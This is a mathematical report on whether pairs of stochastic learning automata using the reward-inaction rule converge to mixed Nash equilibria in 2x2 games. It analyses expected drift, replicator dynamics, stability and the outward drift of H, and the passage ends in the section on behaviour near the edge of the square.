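# Convergence of Stochastic Learning Automata to Mixed Nash Equilibria in Two-Player 2x2 Games

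## The game, the players and what they can see

A learning automaton is a simple learner that has a fixed set of actions and keeps a probability for each. It picks an action at random according to those probabilities and shifts them after each reward or penalty. Psychologists first wrote down such learners to model how animals and people learn by trial and error, and engineers later used them for jobs such as routing traffic through networks. When two automata share an environment and the reward of each depends on what the other does, they are playing a game, even if neither has any representation of an opponent. According to game theory, such a game should settle at a Nash equilibrium, and in many games the only equilibrium requires both players to randomise in exact proportions. Whether two automata guided only by their own rewards reach those proportions and stay there depends on small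 details of how they update, and on what counts as reaching them.

The smallest setting for the problem is a 2x2 game, in which players A and B have two actions each. In each round, both players choose an action simultaneously. A plays its first action with probability p, and B plays its first action with probability q. If A plays action i and B plays action j, A wins the reward with probability d_ij, an entry of the game's matrix D, and otherwise B wins it. Each player then updates its strategy.

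Suppes and Atkinson (1959), in *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Situations, I. The Theory*, had pairs of subjects play games of this form. They noted that the game is strictly constant-sum, since the two win probabilities add to one. Subtracting one half from every entry makes it zero-sum without changing either player's preferences, so researchers call it zero-sum.

One such game will serve as the example throughout. Its entries are A's chances of winning:

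| | B plays action 1 | B plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays action 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A plays action 2 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

Yazidi, Silvestre and Oommen used this game for their simulations in *Solving Two-person Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information using Learning Automata*. They took it from an earlier paper by Lakshmivarahan and Narendra. The numbers are abstract, but they could describe a jammer, A, and a radio transmitter, B, each picking one of two channels. A wins when the message fails to get through. Jamming the channel B is using usually works, and works better on channel 2. If A jams the wrong channel, noise still destroys some messages, more of them on channel 1.

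A general 2x2 game has two matrices, R for A's reward probabilities r_ij and C for B's reward probabilities c_ij, so both players, or neither, may receive a reward in a single round. In the zero-sum case, c_ij = 1 − r_ij and one random draw determines both outcomes.

### Equilibrium by indifference

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can raise its chance of a reward by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is pure if each player always takes the same action, and mixed if both randomise.

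The running game has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell of the matrix one player would do better by switching actions. When both players choose action 1, A wins 60 per cent of rounds. B does better by switching to action 2, which cuts A's wins to 20 per cent. A then does better by switching to action 2, which wins 90 per cent. B responds by returning to action 1, which cuts A's wins to 35 per cent, and A then returns to action 1 as well.

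To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose that A randomises in equilibrium and that one of its actions wins more often than the other against B's current q. Then A would gain by playing the better action every time, and the pair of strategies was no equilibrium after all. So A's two actions must win equally often. Their win probabilities are

- action 1: 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.4q
- action 2: 0.35q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.55q

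and these agree when 0.95q = 0.7, which gives q_opt = 0.7368. The same argument applied to B compares A's win probability against B's first action, 0.35 + 0.25p, with A's win probability against B's second, 0.9 − 0.7p. They agree when 0.95p = 0.55, so p_opt = 0.5789. Putting either number back in gives A a win probability of 0.4947, the value of the game: A can secure that much by playing p_opt, whatever B does, and B can hold A to it by playing q_opt. The game leans very slightly towards B. In general, with L = d11 + d22 − d12 − d21, the equilibrium is p_opt = (d22 − d21)/L and q_opt = (d22 − d12)/L. With two matrices, p_opt = (c22 − c21)/(c11 + c22 − c12 − c21) and q_opt = (r22 − r12)/(r11 + r22 − r12 − r21).

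In these formulas, each player's payoffs determine the other's probability. If B plays q_opt, A therefore wins 0.4947 of the time whatever p it uses, and has no reason of its own to prefer p = 0.5789. But if A moves away from 0.5789, B can take advantage of it. At p = 0.7, for example, B can switch entirely to action 2 and hold A to 0.41. This is awkward for a learner that observes only its own rewards, because they don't show that p is wrong until the opponent has changed its strategy.

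### Three types of game

The signs of four payoff differences sort all 2x2 games without ties into three types. For A, the differences are r11 − r21, the gain from playing action 1 rather than action 2 when B plays its first action, and r12 − r22, the same gain when B plays its second. If the two have the same sign, A has a dominant action, one that is better whatever B does. Otherwise, A's best action depends on B's. For B, the corresponding differences are c11 − c12 and c21 − c22.

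A game is of dominance type when (r11 − r21)(r12 − r22) > 0 or (c11 − c12)(c21 − c22) > 0. If either player has a dominant action, the game has a single pure equilibrium, because the other player plays its best reply to that action. Yazidi and colleagues give the example D = (0.6, 0.8; 0.35, 0.9), where the semicolon separates the rows. A has no dominant action, but B always does better with its first action, and A's best reply to that is its own first action.

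When both products are negative, neither player has a dominant action, and the sign of (r11 − r21)(c11 − c12) determines which equilibria the game has. If it is negative, one player always gains by switching actions, whichever cell they are in, so the best responses cycle round the matrix and the only equilibrium is mixed. This is the matching-pennies type, named after the game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The running game is of this type because r11 − r21 = 0.25, r12 − r22 = −0.7, c11 − c12 = −0.4 and c21 − c22 = 0.55, which makes both products negative, and 0.25 × (−0.4) is also negative.

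If the sign is positive, the game is of coordination type, with two pure equilibria and a mixed one between them. For example, if both players win with probability 0.8 when they choose the same action and 0.2 when they do not, then both choosing action 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing action 2. The mixed equilibrium is at p = q = 0.5, where each player wins half the time. No zero-sum game can be of this type. If the matching pairs were both equilibria, A's preferences would require r11 > r21 and r22 > r12, and B's opposite interests would require r12 > r11 and r21 > r22. Together these give r11 > r21 > r22 > r12 > r11, which is impossible.

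### What a learning automaton has to go on

Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in their survey *Learning Automata*, define a learning automaton as a stochastic automaton that operates in a random environment and updates its action probabilities to improve its performance in some specified sense. They give the example of a student answering a multiple-choice question from an unreliable teacher. The teacher sometimes rejects the right answer and sometimes accepts a wrong one, but rejects the right answer least often. The student can only keep answering and gradually favour the answers the teacher has accepted.

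In a game, the opponent and chance together take the place of the teacher. After each round, A knows only its own action and whether it received a reward or a penalty. It does not know B's action, B's probabilities or the payoff matrix. Fictitious play, a classical method in which each player tallies the opponent's past actions and plays the best reply to the tally, requires both the opponent's actions and the matrix. Yazidi and colleagues stress that a player may not know that it has an opponent and may think it is playing against nature, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. Suppes and Atkinson ran some of their experiments without telling the subjects that they were interacting.

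Each automaton can detect its opponent only through changes in its own rewards. When B plays q = 0.5, A's first action wins 40 per cent of the time and its second 62.5 per cent. When B plays q = 0.9, the first wins 56 per cent and the second 40.5 per cent. A's better action switches from the second to the first as q rises past 0.7368, so results about a single automaton in an unchanging environment do not automatically apply.

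### The reward-inaction rule

The rule at the centre of the subject is the reward-inaction rule, L_R-I for short, where the L stands for "linear". After a reward, the probability of the action just taken moves a fraction θ of the remaining distance towards one. After a penalty nothing changes. For player A:

- reward after action 1: p becomes p + θ(1 − p)
- reward after action 2: p becomes p − θp
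- penalty after either action: p stays as it is

B does the same with q. The learning rate θ is a small number between zero and one. Other rules also change the probabilities after a penalty, which matters a good deal for mixed equilibria.

Take θ = 0.1, a very large value for practical use but convenient on paper, and start the running game at p = q = 0.5. Each pair of actions then comes up a quarter of the time, and one round can go as follows:

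| Actions (A, B) | Chance that A wins | New (p, q) if A wins | New (p, q) if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | (0.55, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.55) |
| 1, 2 | 0.2 | (0.55, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.45) |
| 2, 1 | 0.35 | (0.45, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.55) |
| 2, 2 | 0.9 | (0.45, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.45) |

The game is zero-sum and the loser does not update, so only the winner's strategy changes. A single update can favour the worse action. Suppose A plays action 1, B plays action 2, and A wins. Against B's action 2, A's action 1 had a 20 per cent chance of winning and A's action 2 had 90, yet the probability p of action 1 rises to 0.55. If A loses, which is more likely, A's strategy does not change. The correction comes only over many rounds, as the better action collects more rewards.

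The size of a step depends on the current value of p. At p = 0.9, a reward for action 1 raises p by 0.01, to 0.91, while a reward for action 2 lowers it by 0.09, to 0.81. But A plays action 2 only a ninth as often, so if both actions are equally likely to be rewarded when played, the two effects balance and p does not change on average. This balance links the rule to the replicator equation, a differential equation in which an action's probability grows in proportion to its payoff advantage.

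### Where the rule came from

The idea of changing a response probability step by step comes from the mathematical psychology of the early 1950s. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, fitted such a model to rats in a T-maze, dogs learning to avoid a shock, and people choosing between two options. In one special case they analyzed, one of two possible events leaves the probability unchanged, as in reward-inaction. In the Soviet Union, Tsetlin (1961), in *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata*, instead studied machines with a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. Krylov and Tsetlin then had such machines play games against one another. Varsavskij and Vorontsova (1963), in *On the behavior of stochastic automata with a variable structure*, let the probabilities themselves change with experience, which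 reduced the number of states a learner needed, according to Narendra and Thathachar. Shapiro and Narendra later arrived at the reward-inaction rule independently of the psychologists and brought it into engineering.

Early results covered games with a pure equilibrium. In *Two Person Zero-Sum Sequential Stochastic Games with Imperfect and Incomplete Information*, Lakshmivarahan (1981) extended the theory to zero-sum games that may not have one. The running example in this report is a game of this kind.

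### What "converges" can mean

Papers in this field say that a pair of automata converges to the mixed equilibrium and may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that the expected strategy converges. This means that if the same pair of learners is run many times from the same start, the average of p over all the runs at round t approaches p_opt as t grows. This average is a poor guide to any one run. If 579 runs out of 1,000 ended with A always playing action 1 and the other 421 with A always playing action 2, the average would be 0.579, very close to p_opt, even though A would not be randomising in any run. The convergence theorem of Yazidi and colleagues is of this kind. It also states that the win probability computed from the two average strategies tends to the value of the game. A's actual average win probability can differ from that figure because p and q may vary together from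 run to run. In the running game, the gap is 0.95 times their covariance.

A more useful claim is that p and q, though they never stop moving, are eventually close to (p_opt, q_opt) in nearly all rounds, and closer when θ is smaller. This is called convergence in distribution, because the distribution of the values settles even though the values themselves do not. Narendra and Thathachar describe this behaviour for a single automaton under a rule that reacts to both rewards and penalties. The starting point does not affect the automaton's long-run distribution, and suitable parameters make the variance arbitrarily small.

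Convergence with probability one is stronger, since it means that p approaches a definite limit in practically every run. With a fixed θ, p cannot converge to a mixed equilibrium in this sense. At p = 0.5789 and θ = 0.1, for example, the next reward moves p to 0.6211 or 0.5211, and in a zero-sum game rewards never stop. Convergence with probability one also doesn't guarantee a good limit. A single automaton using reward-inaction in an unchanging environment converges with probability one to always playing one of its actions, which may be the worse one.

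Several early papers confused expectations with individual runs. They reasoned that the expected probability of the better action rises every round and cannot exceed one, so it must tend to one, and so must the probability in each run. Narendra and Thathachar pointed out that neither step follows, since a rising sequence can level off below one. Their survey therefore downgraded the reward-inaction rule, which its introducers had reported to be optimal. With a small enough θ, the rule can come as close to optimal as desired, but it cannot be exactly optimal.

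Finally, a strategy's average over time may converge when the strategy itself does not. If p alternated forever between 0.4 and 0.7578, spending equal time at each, its running average would tend to 0.5789. Suppes and Atkinson distinguished the two limits, noting that if the probability has a limit, its time average has the same one, but the reverse need not hold. Yazidi and colleagues measured their error by averaging each player's probability over the last tenth of a run of five million rounds and comparing the result with the equilibrium. That error could be small whether the strategy stays at (0.5789, 0.7368) or circles it at a distance.

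## The expected change per round and where it vanishes

Whether a pair of automata settles at (0.5789, 0.7368) or circles around it depends largely on how the update rule moves the players on average. A single round of reward-inaction can push p in the wrong direction, but the average change over all possible outcomes of the round, called the expected increment, depends only on the current p and q and the payoffs. Most of the theory starts by working out the expected increment's direction and where it is zero.

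### Four outcomes, one formula

Four pairs of actions can come up, and in each of them p changes only if A receives a reward.

| Actions (A, B) | Chance of this pair | Chance of a reward for A | Change in p after a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | pq | r11 | +θ(1 − p) |
| 1, 2 | p(1 − q) | r12 | +θ(1 − p) |
| 2, 1 | (1 − p)q | r21 | −θp |
| 2, 2 | (1 − p)(1 − q) | r22 | −θp |

Multiplying across each row and adding the rows gives the expected change in p. The two rows in which A plays action 1 contribute θp(1 − p)[r11q + r12(1 − q)], where the bracketed term is A's chance of winning with action 1 against B's current strategy. The two rows in which A plays action 2 contribute −θp(1 − p)[r21q + r22(1 − q)], where the bracketed term is the same chance for action 2. So the expected change in p is θp(1 − p) times the payoff advantage of action 1 over action 2.

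The factor p(1 − p) is the probability that A plays an action times the size of the step after a reward, and it is the same for both actions. It slows learning near p = 0 and p = 1. Because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, the same advantage moves p about 25 times more slowly at p = 0.99.

The same steps give an expected change in q of θq(1 − q) times the advantage of B's first action. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (Hassan, Oommen and Yazidi, 2022) carries out this calculation for a wider family of rules, which keep every probability above a small limit p_min. With p_min = 0, its formula reduces to this one.

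Each advantage is a straight line in the opponent's probability, and it crosses zero where the opponent makes the player indifferent. Let L = r11 + r22 − r12 − r21 as before, and let L' be the same combination of B's payoffs, c11 + c22 − c12 − c21. As long as neither is zero, the expected increment is θW(p, q), where W has the components

- W1 = L p(1 − p)(q − q_opt)
- W2 = L' q(1 − q)(p − p_opt)

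In the running game, L = 0.95 and L' = −0.95. At p = q = 0.5 with θ = 0.1, p falls by 0.0056 per round on average and q rises by 0.0019. A single reward there moves a probability by 0.05, so the average change is small compared with the individual steps.

The sign of W1 depends only on q, and the sign of W2 only on p. If q is below 0.7368, p drifts down even when it is already below p_opt. Each player drifts towards the action that currently does better against the other player, not towards its own equilibrium probability.

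### The replicator equation

If θ is small, p and q hardly change over a few dozen rounds, so we can treat the drift as continuous. Let each round take θ units of a new time variable τ. The average motion then follows the differential equations dp/dτ = W1 and dq/dτ = W2.

Evolutionary biologists already had these equations. In a population with several types, the replicator equation sets the relative growth rate of each type's share equal to that type's payoff minus the population's average payoff. If two types have shares p and 1 − p and payoffs D1 and D2, the average payoff is pD1 + (1 − p)D2. The first type's payoff exceeds this by (1 − p)(D1 − D2), so p grows at the rate p(1 − p)(D1 − D2), which is W1. Here A is a population of action-1 and action-2 players who meet members of a second population, B. In the learning model, A is a single player and p is its probability of choosing action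 1.

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, showed that a version of Bush and Mosteller's learning theory, applied to games, becomes the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. In this limit, the steps shrink towards zero while the rounds come correspondingly faster. Their stated purpose was to give evolutionary game theory a non-biological interpretation.

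The rule they analysed goes back to the economist John Cross, who proposed it in 1973. Payoffs are numbers between zero and one, and the probability of the action just taken moves towards one by θ times the payoff times the remaining distance. If every payoff is zero or one, this is exactly the reward-inaction rule. If A instead receives a fixed payoff of 0.6 whenever both play action 1, rather than a full reward 60 per cent of the time, the average step is the same and so is the differential equation. Only the scatter around the average changes, because the squared step averages 0.36 of its maximum instead of 0.6.

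The link does not extend to every rule in the Bush–Mosteller family. In the abstract of the working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin give conditions for it and report that, where these fail, the replicator process still shapes the limit but a second effect, probability matching, enters as well. (Probability matching means choosing options in proportion to how often they pay, instead of settling on the best one.)

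The result has since become standard in machine learning. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) restates it as a lemma about Cross learning in two-player games and classifies Cross learning as a kind of learning automaton. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) includes it in a dictionary between the two fields that equates a population share with a policy's action probability.

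### Where the average motion stops

A stationary point is a pair (p, q) at which W1 and W2 are both zero. W1 is zero if p = 0, p = 1 or q = q_opt, and W2 is zero if q = 0, q = 1 or p = p_opt. In a game with a mixed equilibrium, p_opt and q_opt both lie strictly between zero and one, so there are five stationary points, namely the four corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the interior point (p_opt, q_opt).

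In a game of dominance type, the expected change vanishes only at the corners. In the example D = (0.6, 0.8; 0.35, 0.9), A is indifferent when q = 0.2857, but the formula for p_opt gives 1.57, which is not a probability. B is therefore never indifferent, and q keeps drifting whenever it is strictly between zero and one.

All four corners are stationary whether or not they are equilibria, and in the running game none of them is. At p = 1, A never plays action 2 and so can never receive a reward for it, however good it would be. The corners are also absorbing, meaning that the actual process stops there, because each player can only reinforce the one action they still play.

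### Testing a stationary point

The expected increment can be zero at both stable and unstable points, which differ in whether a small displacement shrinks or grows.

Suppose the players are slightly off a stationary point, by u in p and v in q. To a first approximation W changes in proportion to u and v, and the proportions are its partial derivatives at that point:

- ∂W1/∂p = L(1 − 2p)(q − q_opt)
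- ∂W1/∂q = L p(1 − p)
- ∂W2/∂p = L' q(1 − q)
- ∂W2/∂q = L'(1 − 2q)(p − p_opt)

Arrange these in a 2x2 matrix, with the derivatives of W1 in the top row. Displacements then evolve as combinations of e^(λτ), where λ stands for the two eigenvalues of the matrix. These are the solutions of λ² − (trace)λ + (determinant) = 0, in which the trace is the sum of the two diagonal entries and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues and the determinant equals their product, which gives a quick test:

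- If the trace is negative and the determinant positive, both eigenvalues have negative real parts. Every small displacement dies out and the point is stable.
- If the determinant is negative, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. The point attracts from one direction and repels along another, and mathematicians call it a saddle.
- If the trace is positive and the determinant positive, displacements grow.
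- If the trace is zero and the determinant positive, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. Displacements rotate, and to first order they neither grow nor shrink.

Hassan and colleagues use the same two signs for their rule with barriers, but conclude from them that the matrix is negative definite. This stronger property does not follow for a matrix that isn't symmetric. Eigenvalues with negative real parts are enough for stability.

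At a corner the off-diagonal entries vanish, so the eigenvalues are simply the diagonal entries. Each one turns out to be what a player would gain by switching to its other action. For the running game they are:

| Corner (p, q) | A's gain from switching | B's gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| (1, 0) | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| (0, 0) | −0.70 | 0.55 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.55 |

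Every corner is a saddle, where one player has no incentive to switch and the other drifts away. Following the positive entries takes the pair from (1, 1) to (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and back to (1, 1), which is the cycle of best responses. In games with a pure equilibrium, both entries at its corner are negative as long as switching would lower each player's payoff, so the corner attracts.

At the mixed equilibrium it is the diagonal entries that vanish, because q − q_opt and p − p_opt are both zero. The trace is therefore zero, and the eigenvalues satisfy

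λ² = L L' p_opt(1 − p_opt) q_opt(1 − q_opt).

The analysis depends on the sign of LL'. In a game with a mixed equilibrium, L has the same sign as r11 − r21 and L' has the same sign as c11 − c12, so LL' is negative for matching-pennies games and positive for coordination games.

In the running game the off-diagonal entries are 0.2316 and −0.1842. Their product is −0.0427, and the eigenvalues are ±0.2065i. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) also find purely imaginary eigenvalues in a matching-pennies game with payoffs between −2.3 and 1 and an equilibrium at p = 14/47, q = 33/47. Near an equilibrium with purely imaginary eigenvalues, one full turn takes 2π divided by the magnitude of the eigenvalue. For the running game that is 30.4 units of τ, or about 3,040 rounds at θ = 0.01 and 30,400 at θ = 0.001.

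In the coordination game in which both players win with probability 0.8 when their actions match and 0.2 otherwise, L and L' are both 1.2 and the eigenvalues are +0.3 and −0.3. Displacements that move p and q in opposite directions have the negative eigenvalue and die out. Displacements that move them in the same direction, towards one of the two pure equilibria, have the positive eigenvalue and grow by a factor of e every 333 rounds at θ = 0.01. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle, and a pair of learners that starts there soon drifts away.

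Flache and Macy studied learners who compare each payoff with an aspiration level and become less likely to repeat an action whose payoff falls short of it. They defined a "self-correcting equilibrium" as a point where the expected change is zero and both reward and punishment remain possible, but such a point need not be stable. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) gives a counterexample in a Stag Hunt, a coordination game in which mutual cooperation is best for both players but cooperating alone is worst. The point (0.5, 0.5) in this game meets the definition but is a saddle, so learners do not reliably return to it after a deviation. The paper therefore requires a self-correcting equilibrium to be a stable point of the differential equation.

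The zero trace is not an accident of the example. A's advantage depends on what B does and not on A's own p, so at a point where A is indifferent, moving p alone leaves A indifferent. Nothing in A's own rewards pulls p back. Bauer and colleagues cite the general version: when each player has its own population, the replicator dynamics cannot have an asymptotically stable equilibrium in which the players randomise over all their actions. (Asymptotically stable means that nearby motion stays nearby and eventually converges.)

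The dynamics differ when a single population plays against itself, because both players then choose action 1 with the same probability p. The advantage of action 1 is proportional to p − p_opt, and if L is negative, action 1 is the worse choice whenever p exceeds p_opt. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) reports that the one-population equation typically converges to mixed equilibria, while the two-population equation converges only to strict pure ones. Two separate automata correspond to the two-population case, so textbook pictures of a population settling into a stable mixture do not apply to them.

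### Why the average motion goes round in circles

Purely imaginary eigenvalues leave the question open. They come from a first-order approximation, and the terms it ignores could make the motion spiral slowly inwards or outwards. To settle the matter one needs something that holds exactly, and for zero-sum games there is a quantity that the motion never changes:

H = p_opt ln p + (1 − p_opt) ln(1 − p) + q_opt ln q + (1 − q_opt) ln(1 − q).

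We can check this by differentiating the two terms in p with respect to p, which gives p_opt/p − (1 − p_opt)/(1 − p) = (p_opt − p)/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying by dp/dτ = L p(1 − p)(q − q_opt) gives −L(p − p_opt)(q − q_opt). Similarly, the two terms in q give −L'(p − p_opt)(q − q_opt). In a zero-sum game L' = −L, so the two contributions cancel at every moment.

H has a single peak, at the mixed equilibrium, and falls without limit towards the edges of the square. Its level curves are therefore nested closed loops around the equilibrium. The average motion stays on the loop it starts on, so it can neither converge to the equilibrium nor reach the edge.

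In the running game, H is −1.257 at the equilibrium and −1.386 at the starting point p = q = 0.5. The points where H = −1.386 form a loop on which p ranges from 0.33 to 0.80 and q from 0.49 to 0.91. Both players start by splitting their time evenly between the channels. The jammer does better on channel 2 and jams channel 1 less and less, while the transmitter drifts to channel 1. Once the transmitter is on channel 1 more than 73.68 per cent of the time, channel 1 becomes the better one to jam and the jammer comes back. The transmitter keeps moving towards channel 1 until the jammer's p has risen past 0.5789, then retreats, and both return to their starting point.

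The difference between H at the equilibrium and H at the current strategies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium strategy and the current one, summed over the two players. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, describe it as a well-known tool for understanding the long-run behaviour of the replicator dynamics. By this measure, the distance to the equilibrium is constant.

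For matching-pennies games that are not zero-sum, multiplying the p terms by the absolute value of L' and the q terms by the absolute value of L makes the sum constant again. Hassan and colleagues test their rule on a game with R = (0.2, 0.6; 0.4, 0.5) and C = (0.4, 0.25; 0.3, 0.6), where L = −0.3 and L' = 0.45. Under the plain rule, the average motion in this game keeps 0.45 times the p terms plus 0.3 times the q terms constant, and also follows closed loops, around (0.6667, 0.3333). In a coordination game, L and L' have the same sign, so one weight must be negative and the level curves do not close around the equilibrium, as expected at a saddle.

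Over one full circuit of a loop, p and q average exactly their equilibrium values. In the running game, ln(q/(1 − q)) changes at the rate 0.55 − 0.95p, which is B's advantage from its first action. Since q returns to its starting value after a circuit, this rate must average zero, so p must average 0.5789. The same argument gives an average of 0.7368 for q. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm list the general result, that time averages converge to a fully mixed equilibrium in zero-sum games, among the basic properties of the replicator dynamics, and extend it to a wider class of learning processes.

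The rate of change of ln p must also average zero over a loop. Combined with the previous fact, this makes the covariance of p and q over the loop zero, so the average payoffs match those at the equilibrium, where A wins 0.4947 of the time. Yazidi and colleagues measured error using long-run averages of strategies, which are therefore the same for a loop that passes close to the edges of the square as for one that stays near the equilibrium.

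### From the average to an actual run

An actual run is a sequence of random jumps, and the differential equation describes only their average. At p = q = 0.5 in the running game, p drifts by about 0.056θ per round, while the random part of its change has a standard deviation of about 0.35θ, more than six times as much. Over a handful of rounds, the noise hides the drift.

Over many rounds, the drift outweighs the noise because it keeps the same sign while the noise partly cancels. The drift adds up to about 0.05 in 1/θ rounds, whatever θ is. The noise grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so over the same 1/θ rounds it adds up to about 0.35√θ, which is 0.011 for θ = 0.001 and 0.0011 for θ = 0.00001. With smaller steps, the run therefore follows the average more closely, provided that it gets proportionally more rounds.

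Norman, in *Markov Processes and Learning Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem, and results on learning automata have leaned on it ever since. Bauer and colleagues restate it, leaving out one part. It applies to any process in which the next state depends only on the present one and chance, and whose steps scale with a small parameter θ. Its main conditions are these:

- The average step from a state x is θw(x), with an error of order θ² at most.
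- The variance of the step is θ²s(x), apart from terms that become negligible as θ shrinks.
- The average cubed length of the step is of order θ³, which rules out rare large jumps.
- The functions w and s are smooth enough. In technical terms w has a bounded derivative, and that derivative and s are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

The reward-inaction rule meets the conditions because no probability moves by more than θ in a round, the average step is exactly θW(p, q), and W and the variance are polynomials on the unit square.

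For any fixed time T, such as the 30 units of τ that one circuit takes, Norman's theorem shows that over the first T/θ rounds the variance of the state is at most a constant times θ, and its mean stays within a constant times θ of the solution of the differential equation with the same starting point. A typical run therefore stays within a distance of order √θ of the loop. As θ goes to zero, the difference between the state and the solution, divided by √θ, approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Norman (1974), in *A Central Limit theorem for Markov Processes that Move by Small Steps*, attributes this result for finite times to earlier work and extends it to the case in which τ goes to infinity as θ goes to zero.

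The theorem's constants depend on the finite horizon T, so for a fixed θ it guarantees nothing about a run that goes on forever. The version that Hassan and colleagues quote covers the long run by adding the condition that w has exactly one zero and that its slope there is not positive. All runs then gather around that zero, whatever their starting point, with a variance of order θ that does not depend on how long the game has lasted.

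The plain reward-inaction rule fails this condition, because W has five zeros in a game with a mixed equilibrium. Two automata that start at the corner (1, 1) stay there for ever, as do two that start at (0, 0), so the long-run distribution depends on the starting point. Even a single automaton in an unchanging environment fails the condition, because its expected change is proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. Excluding the corners would still leave a problem at the mixed equilibrium of a matching-pennies game. In two dimensions, the counterpart of a negative slope is a pair of eigenvalues with negative real parts, and at that equilibrium the real parts are zero.

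Izquierdo and colleagues study a related model, the aspiration learners of Macy and Flache. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the differential equation has a properly stable point at which each player cooperates 37 per cent of the time. Mutual cooperation is also absorbing in that game, and in some of Macy and Flache's experiments every run locked into it. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the differential equation predicts early play well, particularly when learning is slow, but can wrongly predict where play ends.

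Even a stable point there does not hold the automata permanently, and a loop holds them less well because nothing returns them to it after a random step moves them to a neighbouring loop. Bauer and colleagues therefore expect Cross learning to depart quickly from the replicator dynamics in games of this kind.

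## Why the reward-inaction rule loses the mixed equilibrium

In a matching-pennies game, the average motion of the players' strategies follows a closed loop, and H, the quantity that labels the loops, stays constant. An actual run leaves its loop because every reward moves a strategy by a finite step, even at the mixed equilibrium. In the long run, these steps on average move the strategies outwards, until one player stops using one of its actions altogether.

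### The outward drift

Near the mixed equilibrium, the two automata behave like a walker who takes short steps in random directions near the centre of a circular field. Steps straight in and straight out cancel, but a step tangent to the walker's current circle around the centre lands slightly outside that circle, so the average squared distance from the centre grows with every step.

Suppose A wins with action 1. The update multiplies 1 − p by 1 − θ and multiplies p by 1 + θ(1 − p)/p, so H changes by

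p_opt ln(1 + θ(1 − p)/p) + (1 − p_opt) ln(1 − θ).

For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. The x terms, averaged over the round's possible outcomes, give the change in H under the average motion, which is zero in a zero-sum game. This leaves the squared terms, which always lower H.

At the equilibrium, a win for A with action 1 lowers H by (θ²/2)(1 − p)/p, and a win with action 2 lowers it by (θ²/2)p/(1 − p). A plays the two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, and both are equally likely to win, so a win for A lowers H by (θ²/2)[(1 − p) + p] = θ²/2 on average. The same holds for B. Since exactly one of them wins each round, H falls by θ²/2 per round on average, whatever the payoffs of the zero-sum game.

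The expected change in H varies across the square, but it is negative at every interior point and for every learning rate θ, because ln(1 + x) is smaller than x for every nonzero x. The drift therefore never turns inwards.

This doesn't require random rewards either. If the players in the running game received the fixed payoffs 0.6, 0.2 and so on, as under Cross's rule, their random choice of actions would still lower H by about 0.32θ² per round at the equilibrium. The weighted version of H falls in the same way in matching-pennies games that aren't zero-sum.

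### How long the players stay near the equilibrium

At a loss of θ²/2 per round, H changes substantially after roughly 1/θ² rounds. In the running game, H is 0.129 lower on the loop through p = q = 0.5 than at the equilibrium, so players who start at the equilibrium take about 0.26/θ² rounds, on average, to drift out to that loop.

| Learning rate θ | Rounds for one circuit near the equilibrium | Average rounds to drift from the equilibrium to the loop through (0.5, 0.5) |
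|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,040 | 2,600 |
| 0.001 | 30,400 | 260,000 |
| 0.0001 | 304,000 | 26 million |
| 0.00001 | 3.04 million | 2.6 billion |

At θ = 0.01, the players move far from the mixed equilibrium before completing a single circuit around it, so the cycling is hardly visible. At θ = 0.00001, they complete about 850 circuits first, and a few million rounds of play would look like a steady cycle.

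This drift is compatible with Norman's theorem, which covers only T/θ rounds for a fixed T. The drift takes 1/θ² rounds, which is more than T/θ for any fixed T once θ is small enough. Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, attributes the same limitation in Cross's rule to step sizes that do not shrink over time.

Simulations of a different learning rule show the same kind of scaling. In *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011) had players keep a running score for each action and update their strategies only after a batch of N rounds, so a larger N meant less noise. They started pairs of players at the mixed equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and measured how long the strategies took to move a distance of 0.1 away. When the rule's memory-loss parameter was set so that the equilibrium neither attracted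 nor repelled, the escape time grew as N to the power 0.98, nearly in proportion to N. It grew faster when the equilibrium was stable and more slowly when it was unstable. For the automata, 1/θ corresponds to N, and the drift takes about 1/θ units of the time variable τ, or 1/θ² rounds.

### What happens near the edge

The drift speeds up as p moves away from the equilibrium. With q at q_opt, H falls nearly three times as fast at p = 0.1 as at the equilibrium, and nearly 29 times as fast at p = 0.01, provided θ is much smaller than p. This happens because a reward for a rarely played action raises its probability by almost θ, a large step relative to that probability.

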